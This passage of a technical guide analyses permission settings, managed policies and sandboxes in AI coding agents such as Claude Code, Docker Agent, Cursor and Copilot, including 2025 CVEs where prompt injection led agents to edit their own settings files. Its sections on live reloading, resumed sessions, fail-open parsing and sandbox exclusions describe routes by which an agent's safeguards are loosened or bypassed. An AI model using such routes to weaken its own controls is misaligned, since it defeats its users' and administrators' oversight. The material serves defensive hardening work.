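The main objection is the number of prompts. A team that edits its settings every week would have to approve them every week, and its members might stop reading the prompts. The framework could reduce the number by asking only about changes that loosen the approved version or start something new, such as an allow rule, a hook or a different service address. A new deny rule or welcome message could take effect without approval. Removing a deny rule written by the configuration's author should require approval,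 because the user may have trusted the configuration partly because of that rule.

To show the user only what changed, the framework has to keep a copy of the approved configuration as well as its digest, because the digest can only show that something changed. Keeping the copy seems worth the small amount of storage, since a user is more likely to notice one new hook in a three-line comparison than in a file they have already read.

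### When the agent edits its own settings

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the settings that control it. Text injected into a web page or source file could then lead the model to loosen those settings first and propose the harmful command afterwards. Three vulnerabilities from 2025 involved this kind of edit:

| Identifier | Program | File at risk | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-61593 | Cursor CLI, 1.7 and below | `.cursor/cli.json` | commit 25b418f |
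| CVE-2025-59944 | Cursor editor, 1.6.23 and below | `.cursor/mcp.json` | version 1.7 |
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio | `.vscode/settings.json` | official fix from Microsoft |

Cursor CLI was supposed to protect its settings file from the agent. According to MITRE's *Cursor CLI Agent* (2025), prompt injection could bypass this protection on filesystems that ignore capitalisation. Cursor's check was case-sensitive, so it could fail to match a protected file's name written with different capitalisation. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) describes the same weakness in the Cursor editor.

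The fix for Cursor CLI had not been released by 3 October 2025. Its commit identifier matches the end of the build number 2025.09.17-25b418f, so that build probably contains the fix. The same build fixed the two other Cursor CLI flaws, CVE-2025-61592 and CVE-2025-64109.

MITRE's entry rates the severity at 7.1. According to vuln.today's *Cursor CLI Agent CVE-2025-61593* (2025), the US National Vulnerability Database later raised it to 8.8, treating the attack as easier to carry out. According to the same page, the attack depends on the filesystem and affects macOS and Windows by default but not most Linux machines, which could justify the original judgement.

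The Copilot case is less clearly documented, and accounts differ on which editor had the flaw. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* attributes the flaw to Copilot's ability to change project files without the user's approval, specifically `.vscode/settings.json`, which VS Code uses. Microsoft's description mentions only command injection in "GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio", and the security company Intruder lists Visual Studio 2022 as the affected product. Wiz gives 12 August 2025 as the disclosure date. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists an official fix, a severity of 7.8 and no known exploitation. Given the conflicting accounts, it makes sense for users of either editor to install the updates.

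A framework can protect its settings more reliably by checking which file a path leads to rather than how the path is spelt. Docker Agent's permission patterns ignore capitalisation, so a user's rule against writing to `~/.config/cagent/` would avoid Cursor's particular mistake if it gave the full path. But a rule for the file-writing tool doesn't stop a shell command from changing the same file. It is safest to keep settings and approval records where none of the agent's tools can write.

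### Live reloading and the ConfigChange hook

If a framework reads its settings only at startup, a harmful edit has no effect until the next session. Claude Code instead watches its settings files and applies most edits immediately, including changes to permissions, hooks and credential helpers. It also loads a project settings file created during the session, even if the `.claude` folder didn't exist when the session started.

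A user who sees an agent doing something risky can add a deny rule, and it applies without a restart. But a `git pull`, a build step or the agent itself can also change the project's configuration file, and the next tool call may then run under looser rules.

Anthropic's settings page does not mention a new trust prompt when a trusted folder's settings change. If Claude Code doesn't show one, a colleague's commit could add a hook that takes effect under the user's original approval as soon as the user pulls it. This would be the same gap as in CVE-2025-54136. Adding a harmless hook to a trusted test repository during a session would show whether Claude Code prompts the user again.

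Claude Code runs its `ConfigChange` hook each time it detects a change to a user, project, local or managed settings file. A user could notice these changes by having the hook record them or display a notification.

The hook doesn't run when managed settings arrive through device-management software or the claude.ai console. Anthropic doesn't describe it as covering the scripts that hooks call, or `~/.claude.json`, where Claude Code keeps MCP server configurations and trust decisions. It also appears to miss edits made while Claude Code is closed. Because any settings file can turn off the user's hooks, a malicious edit might disable the hook that should have reported it.

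Docker Agent merges permission rules at startup but rereads prompt files at every turn. An edit to a repository's `AGENTS.md` during a session can therefore change what the model proposes, but not the rules for approving those proposals.

### Resuming an older, looser session

Resuming a saved session can undo a precaution even when no one has loosened a configuration file. Docker Agent stores the approval mode with each session and restores it when the user resumes, without rerunning the precedence chain that chooses the mode for a new session.

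Suppose a user starts a session on Monday with `--safety autonomous`. On Tuesday they save `safety: strict` in their personal file and create an alias called `careful`, which runs the same agent with `--safety strict`. The table shows which mode they get on Wednesday, assuming Monday's session is still the newest.

| Wednesday's command | Mode |
|---|---|
| `docker agent run agent.yaml` | strict |
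| `docker agent run agent.yaml --session -1` | **autonomous** |
| `docker agent run careful --session -1` | **autonomous** |
| `docker agent run agent.yaml --session -1 --safety strict` | strict |

In the second and third rows, `rm -rf build` runs without a prompt unless a deny rule or guard stops it. Only an explicit `--safety` or `--yolo` flag changes a resumed session's mode. Docker's documentation states this directly for aliases, and its permissions page gives the general rule. The results are inferred from that documentation and have not been checked by running the commands.

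A user can easily forget that an old session is autonomous, because they may have switched modes by pressing `A` at an approval prompt, without typing a flag. The reference `-1` can also open a different conversation from the one the user remembers, because it refers to the most recently created session, not the most recently used one.

If the user had no saved mode on Monday, the autonomous mode could have come from `safety: autonomous` in the author's file rather than from the user. Docker assures users that an author's defaults never outrank their own settings, but that stored mode would still apply on Wednesday, despite the strict mode the user saved on Tuesday.

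An advantage of keeping the stored mode is that a session begun in strict mode stays strict even if the user later sets a permissive default. Docker Agent could keep this protection, and also prevent a permissive stored mode from overriding a stricter current one, by applying the stricter of the two. A simpler change would be to show the stored mode on resuming and ask for confirmation if it allows anything the user's current settings would not. Users can't enforce this confirmation themselves with the `on_session_resume` hook, because Docker lists it among the events that can't stop an action.

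Other agents can also inherit the restored mode, because agent switches, handoffs and delegated tasks all keep the active session's mode. Suppose a configuration sets strict mode for an agent that manages a database. If the user starts that agent directly and has set no mode, strict mode applies. If a coordinating agent in an autonomous session delegates a task to it, the database agent works in autonomous mode and the strict setting has no effect.

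If Monday's configuration names a sub-agent by tag, Docker Agent looks up the tag again when the session resumes on Wednesday, so a newer version of the sub-agent can run in the autonomous mode the user chose before that version existed. Passing `--safety strict` when resuming restores the prompts, and pinning the sub-agent to a digest keeps the version the user reviewed. Someone who only wants to reread the conversation can add `--session-read-only`, which displays the history but blocks new messages.

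## Organisation policy, broken settings files and isolation

A company can't rely on every developer to save a strict mode, write a guard and remember the right flag. Claude Code therefore lets an organisation deploy managed settings, which take precedence over the user's files, the repository's files and anything the user passes with `--settings`. Managed settings can protect users from untrusted configurations, but they can also override users' own choices.

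### How managed settings reach a machine

Claude Code looks for managed settings in four places, which Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* ranks from highest to lowest:

| Source | When Claude Code checks for changes | Who can edit it |
|---|---|---|
| the claude.ai console or a company gateway | every hour | the organisation |
| a macOS profile or the machine-wide Windows registry | every 30 minutes | administrators of the machine |
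| `managed-settings.json` in a system folder | when the file changes | administrators of the machine |
| the user's own part of the Windows registry | every 30 minutes | the user |

By default, Claude Code takes its policy from the highest-ranking source that contains one and ignores most of what the others contain. An organisation can therefore lose protections without noticing. Suppose the security team denies reads of `.env` through a file on every laptop, and another team then sets a default model in the console. The console outranks the file, so the deny rule stops applying, even though the console contains no permission rules. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't warn about the sources it skips, although the `/status` command lists them.

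An organisation can avoid this by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `"merge"` in its highest-precedence source. Claude Code then combines the lists from all the administrators' sources and applies the strictest value of each lock. The combined lists include allow rules and hooks, so Anthropic recommends merging only when administrators control every source.

No single policy source covers every kind of session. Cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts don't read files on a developer's laptop. Cowork, a part of the Claude Desktop app that runs on Claude Code, never fetches policy from the console. An organisation that uses both has to deploy its policy twice.

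Changing the service address may also cut a session off from the console, which might let a developer escape the policy. An earlier edition of Anthropic's page says that Claude Code skips this source when `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` points away from Anthropic's service, and the current edition tells administrators to check whether the fetch succeeded in that case. The `allowedProviders` key can prevent this bypass if the organisation deploys it on the machine. Claude Code then refuses any service that isn't on the list, and accepts a custom address only if it matches one the organisation has set.

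### Locks that also discard the user's restrictions

No user or author can override a managed deny rule. But Claude Code merges permission lists from every file, so a trusted repository can still add allow rules of its own. To stop that, an organisation needs a lock, a key that Claude Code reads only from managed settings and that makes it ignore other sources. The locks differ in whether they keep the restrictions that users have added:

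| Lock | What Claude Code ignores | Which of the user's restrictions remain |
|---|---|---|
| `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` | all other allow, ask and deny rules | none of those rules |
| `allowManagedHooksOnly` | the user's and project's hooks, and most plugin hooks | none of those hooks |
| `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` | other lists of permitted MCP servers | lists of denied servers |
| `sandbox.network.allowManagedDomainsOnly` | other lists of permitted domains | lists of denied domains |

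The lock on permission rules can weaken a user's protection. If a user has denied `git push` in their personal file and the organisation turns on this lock, the deny rule stops applying and the command needs at most a confirmation. Anthropic advises administrators to move the deny and ask rules they rely on into managed settings, but an administrator won't know about each user's personal rules. The lock on hooks also disables any personal hook that blocks dangerous commands. Anthropic could make both locks safer by ignoring only settings that loosen the policy, as it already does for MCP servers and domains.

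In an interactive session, Claude Code shows the user an approval dialog before it applies hooks that arrive from the console, because hooks run shell commands.

Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* lists eleven keys that a lower level can tighten, but not loosen, even when the organisation has set them. For example, if the organisation has turned on the classifier that reviews shell commands during planning, a user can turn it off and get prompts for those commands instead. A repository's shared file can't make that particular change.

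The approval mode isn't among the eleven, so an organisation's `acceptEdits` replaces a user's saved `plan`. The user can restore plan mode for one session with `--permission-mode plan`. According to Anthropic, that flag overrides the saved mode, and the entry makes no exception for managed values. An organisation should therefore treat a managed mode as a default and add `disableBypassPermissionsMode` to rule out bypass mode, the most dangerous choice.

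Codex has a similar administrator's file, `requirements.toml`. The security vendor PromptArmor offers a tool, *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, that produces this file for Codex and `managed-settings.json` for Claude Code. PromptArmor advertises controls on permissions, sandboxing, MCP servers and network access. Organisations have a stronger reason to restrict the approval mode in Codex than in Claude Code, because OpenAI's documentation implies that a trusted project's file can turn off all of Codex's approval prompts.

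### When another program starts Claude Code

Claude Desktop, editor extensions and other programs can start Claude Code and pass it their own restrictions, which Anthropic calls parent settings. The `parentSettingsBehavior` key in the organisation's highest-ranked source determines how Claude Code combines these settings with the organisation's policy. Under the default, `"first-wins"`, Claude Code drops the parent settings whenever an administrator's source is present. Under `"merge"`, it keeps the ones that restrict what the agent can do.

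An earlier edition of Anthropic's settings page says this filter lets the other program tighten the policy but not loosen it. According to the current description, however, the program's allow rules and its lists of what sandboxed commands may reach still apply unless the organisation also sets the matching locks. For example, if an organisation relies on Claude Code's default mode to ask before running `npm publish`, the program can remove that prompt by supplying an allow rule for the command. So `"merge"` prevents the program from loosening the policy only when the organisation also sets the locks.

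The default can also remove protections. In some company deployments, Claude Desktop passes Claude Code a list of permitted network destinations, a filesystem sandbox and limits on MCP servers. Anthropic warns that Claude Code ignores these restrictions if an administrator adds a first managed file to the laptop, even one containing only `disableDesktopLocalSessions`, which stops the desktop app from running coding sessions on that machine. Any other managed key has the same effect.

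Locks can also block legitimate work. Cowork gives each session access to the user's folder through allow rules, which `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` discards. In a session that asks before edits, each write then needs the user's approval, but Cowork can't show the prompt, so Claude reports every write as blocked. The administrator has to add an allow rule for those folders to the managed policy.

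### What an individual can lock

People who work alone can use many of the same protections. Anthropic describes no check that ties `managed-settings.json` to an organisation, so someone with administrator rights on their own Linux laptop can apparently save this file as `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "plan",
    "deny": ["Bash(sudo *)"],
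    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  }
}
```

Under the documented order, `plan` now takes precedence over a repository's `acceptEdits`. The repository's setting would have overridden `plan` in the personal file. Starting Claude Code in a test repository that sets `acceptEdits` would confirm that `plan` still applies.

The file's location also determines who can edit it. Changing a system folder normally requires administrator rights, so an agent running under an ordinary account can't loosen the policy. Any program that runs as the user can edit the personal file and the user's part of the Windows registry. Anthropic says `/etc/claude-code` is also writable by the user under WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows.

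`allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` keeps out a repository's allow rules, but it also discards the user's own "Yes, and don't ask again" approvals, so an individual should add it with some care. On an employer's laptop, a policy from the console or device management would also replace most of any settings file the user had written.

Users can lock some safety settings without a managed file. A user without administrator rights can put `disableBypassPermissionsMode` in their personal settings file, and a repository can't undo it. Since version 2.1.314, the same is true of `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which stops Claude Code's file tools from changing anything outside the working directories, except some of the program's own files. It also stops those tools from editing Claude Code's settings files, even inside the project, because such an edit could lift the block. It doesn't limit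 shell commands, so an agent with permission to run them could still use them to change the protected files.

Docker's pages on permissions and hooks describe no layer above the user's personal file. According to Docker, the `--config-dir` flag or an environment variable can also make Docker Agent use a different configuration folder. A company can install a personal file with strict settings on every laptop, but it can't use that file to enforce them. A script that sets the variable could also start an agent without the user's saved mode, deny rules and guards.

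### When a settings file doesn't load

A protection in a file works only if the framework can read the file. A program fails open if an error removes a restriction, and fails closed if the error blocks the action instead. Both frameworks do some of each:

| Problem | What the framework does | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's personal file is invalid, interactive session | offers to fix it, exit or continue without it | nothing, unless they continue |
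| the same file is invalid, run with `-p` | skips it and continues | all their personal settings |
| Claude Code's managed file isn't valid JSON | refuses to start | use of the program |
| a file in Docker Agent's `hooks.d` folder is malformed | skips it and logs a warning | the hooks in that file |
| Docker Agent's `safety` value is misspelt | refuses to load the file | use of the agent |

The riskiest of these is the `-p` run. Suppose a user adds a deny rule to their personal file and leaves a comma after the last entry. Claude Code's settings files are strict JSON, so the comma makes the whole file invalid. In an interactive session, a dialog reports the error. A scheduled `-p` run shows no dialog and continues without the user's deny rules, ask rules and protective hooks, while a valid settings file in the repository can still apply. Anthropic suggests running `claude doctor` after a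 run that ignored a setting, but that check comes after the run has executed its commands.

A script can check the file first:

```sh
python3 -m json.tool ~/.claude/settings.json > /dev/null &&
  claude -p "Update the changelog"
```

This starts Claude Code only if the personal file exists and contains valid JSON. It doesn't detect malformed permission rules, which Claude Code skips while applying the rest of the file.

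Anthropic is stricter about managed settings. Claude Code used to ignore a managed file that wasn't valid JSON, but it now refuses to start, even if another source supplies a valid policy. However, if the operating system denies access to the file and no other administrator's source supplies a policy, every session starts without it. An administrator who accidentally makes the file readable only by root therefore removes the policy for everyone else. The failure is recorded in `/status`, where a developer has no reason to look.

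When just one managed value is invalid, Claude Code generally drops it with a warning and enforces the rest. For some security keys, it substitutes a stricter value instead. For example, it treats an unreadable `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` as true. If it can't read a list of deny or ask rules, it also ignores the allow rules next to it, so that permissions never apply without the restrictions the administrator wrote with them.

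The stricter value isn't always clear. Turning on `disableAllHooks` would also turn off the organisation's own protective hooks, so Claude Code drops an invalid value of that key. If an administrator misspells `plan` as the approval mode, Claude Code uses `default`, which lets the user approve an edit that plan mode would have blocked. These fallbacks also depend on the version, and before version 2.1.283 one invalid value could make Claude Code drop almost the whole sandbox policy.

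If a `tool_guard` hook crashes during a session, Docker Agent refuses the tool call. But if the guard is in a drop-in file in `hooks.d` and the file has a formatting error, Docker Agent never loads the guard, and an author's allow rule can approve the call. Docker intends these files for tools such as editors and terminals, and skips broken ones so that they never stop a run. Skipping broken files suits notification hooks much better than safety checks. It is safer to keep guards in the main personal file and test them after every edit.

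Refusing to start is most disruptive for a large organisation, where one broken file can stop every developer at once. Anthropic avoids some of this risk by ignoring an invalid `requiredMinimumVersion`. An individual at the keyboard loses a minute correcting a comma. A scheduled job that refuses to start may miss a deadline, but its owner learns of the problem, whereas a job that runs without its deny rules can look successful. Claude Code should therefore refuse to start a `-p` run when the user's personal file is broken, perhaps with a flag for people who would rather continue.

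### Enforcement outside the framework

Even when every settings file loads and the right source takes precedence, the framework only controls whether a command starts. An approved shell command runs under the user's account, and the framework does not check each file the program opens or each server it contacts. For this reason, Docker describes its permissions as client-side and recommends a sandbox for stronger isolation. In a sandbox, the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can reach, whatever command started it.

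Sandboxes and approval prompts protect against different mistakes. A sandbox that contains the user's git credentials will let an unwanted `git push` through, while an approval prompt gives the user a chance to stop it. But a prompt can't limit what an approved program does next. Docker (2026) argues that guardrails matter only when something outside the agent enforces them. This claim is too strong, and Docker has an interest in it because it makes sandboxes.

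Claude Code's sandbox and Docker's sandboxes also contain different things:

| | Claude Code's sandbox | Docker's sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | operating-system limits on shell commands | a small virtual machine for each sandbox |
| What runs inside | shell commands and the programs they start | the whole agent |
| An author's hooks | apparently outside | inside |
| What stays exposed by default | most readable files, including credentials | whatever the user brings into the machine |

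Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as isolating the shell commands that Claude runs. A repository's hook isn't one of those commands, so it would run with the user's full access. This is a serious gap when the configuration comes from a stranger, and running the whole agent in a virtual machine closes it.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When turned on, its default settings limit writing to the working directories and a temporary folder, but commands inside it can still read the rest of the disk, including files that contain access keys. Users have to list the credentials they want to hide. For some tools, they can mask a key instead, so that the command receives a placeholder and the sandbox inserts the real key only in requests to servers the user has named. Claude Code doesn't accept masking rules from a repository, because its author could name their own server and receive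 the real key.

A virtual machine doesn't protect anything the user deliberately puts inside it. Docker's post says agents in its sandboxes can still use secrets and open pull requests. An agent that follows injected instructions could therefore misuse a key or send source code to any server it can reach. It could also change a build script that the user later runs outside the sandbox. A user can limit the damage by giving the agent a key with few permissions and reviewing its changes before running them.

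The sandbox's settings need the same protection as the approval mode. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless `failIfUnavailable` is true. Claude can also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is false. The `excludedCommands` key lists commands that run outside the sandbox. Claude Code normally merges this list from every settings file, so a cloned repository can add commands to it, although the usual permission checks still apply to them.

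An individual can prevent this by adding a `sandbox` block to the managed file:

```json
"sandbox": {
  "enabled": true,
  "failIfUnavailable": true,
  "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
  "credentials": {
    "files": [{"path": "~/.aws", "mode": "deny"}]
  }
}
```

Claude Code ignores the repository's list of excluded commands when `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is false in managed settings or in a value passed with `--settings`. Setting it to false in the personal file doesn't have this effect. The block also hides the user's Amazon credentials, but other credentials need their own entries.

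Before version 2.1.324, Claude Code ran sandboxed commands without asking by default. It now puts them through the normal permission checks unless a settings file sets `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` to true. Any settings file can do this, so a user who wants both the sandbox and the prompts can set the key to false in the managed block.
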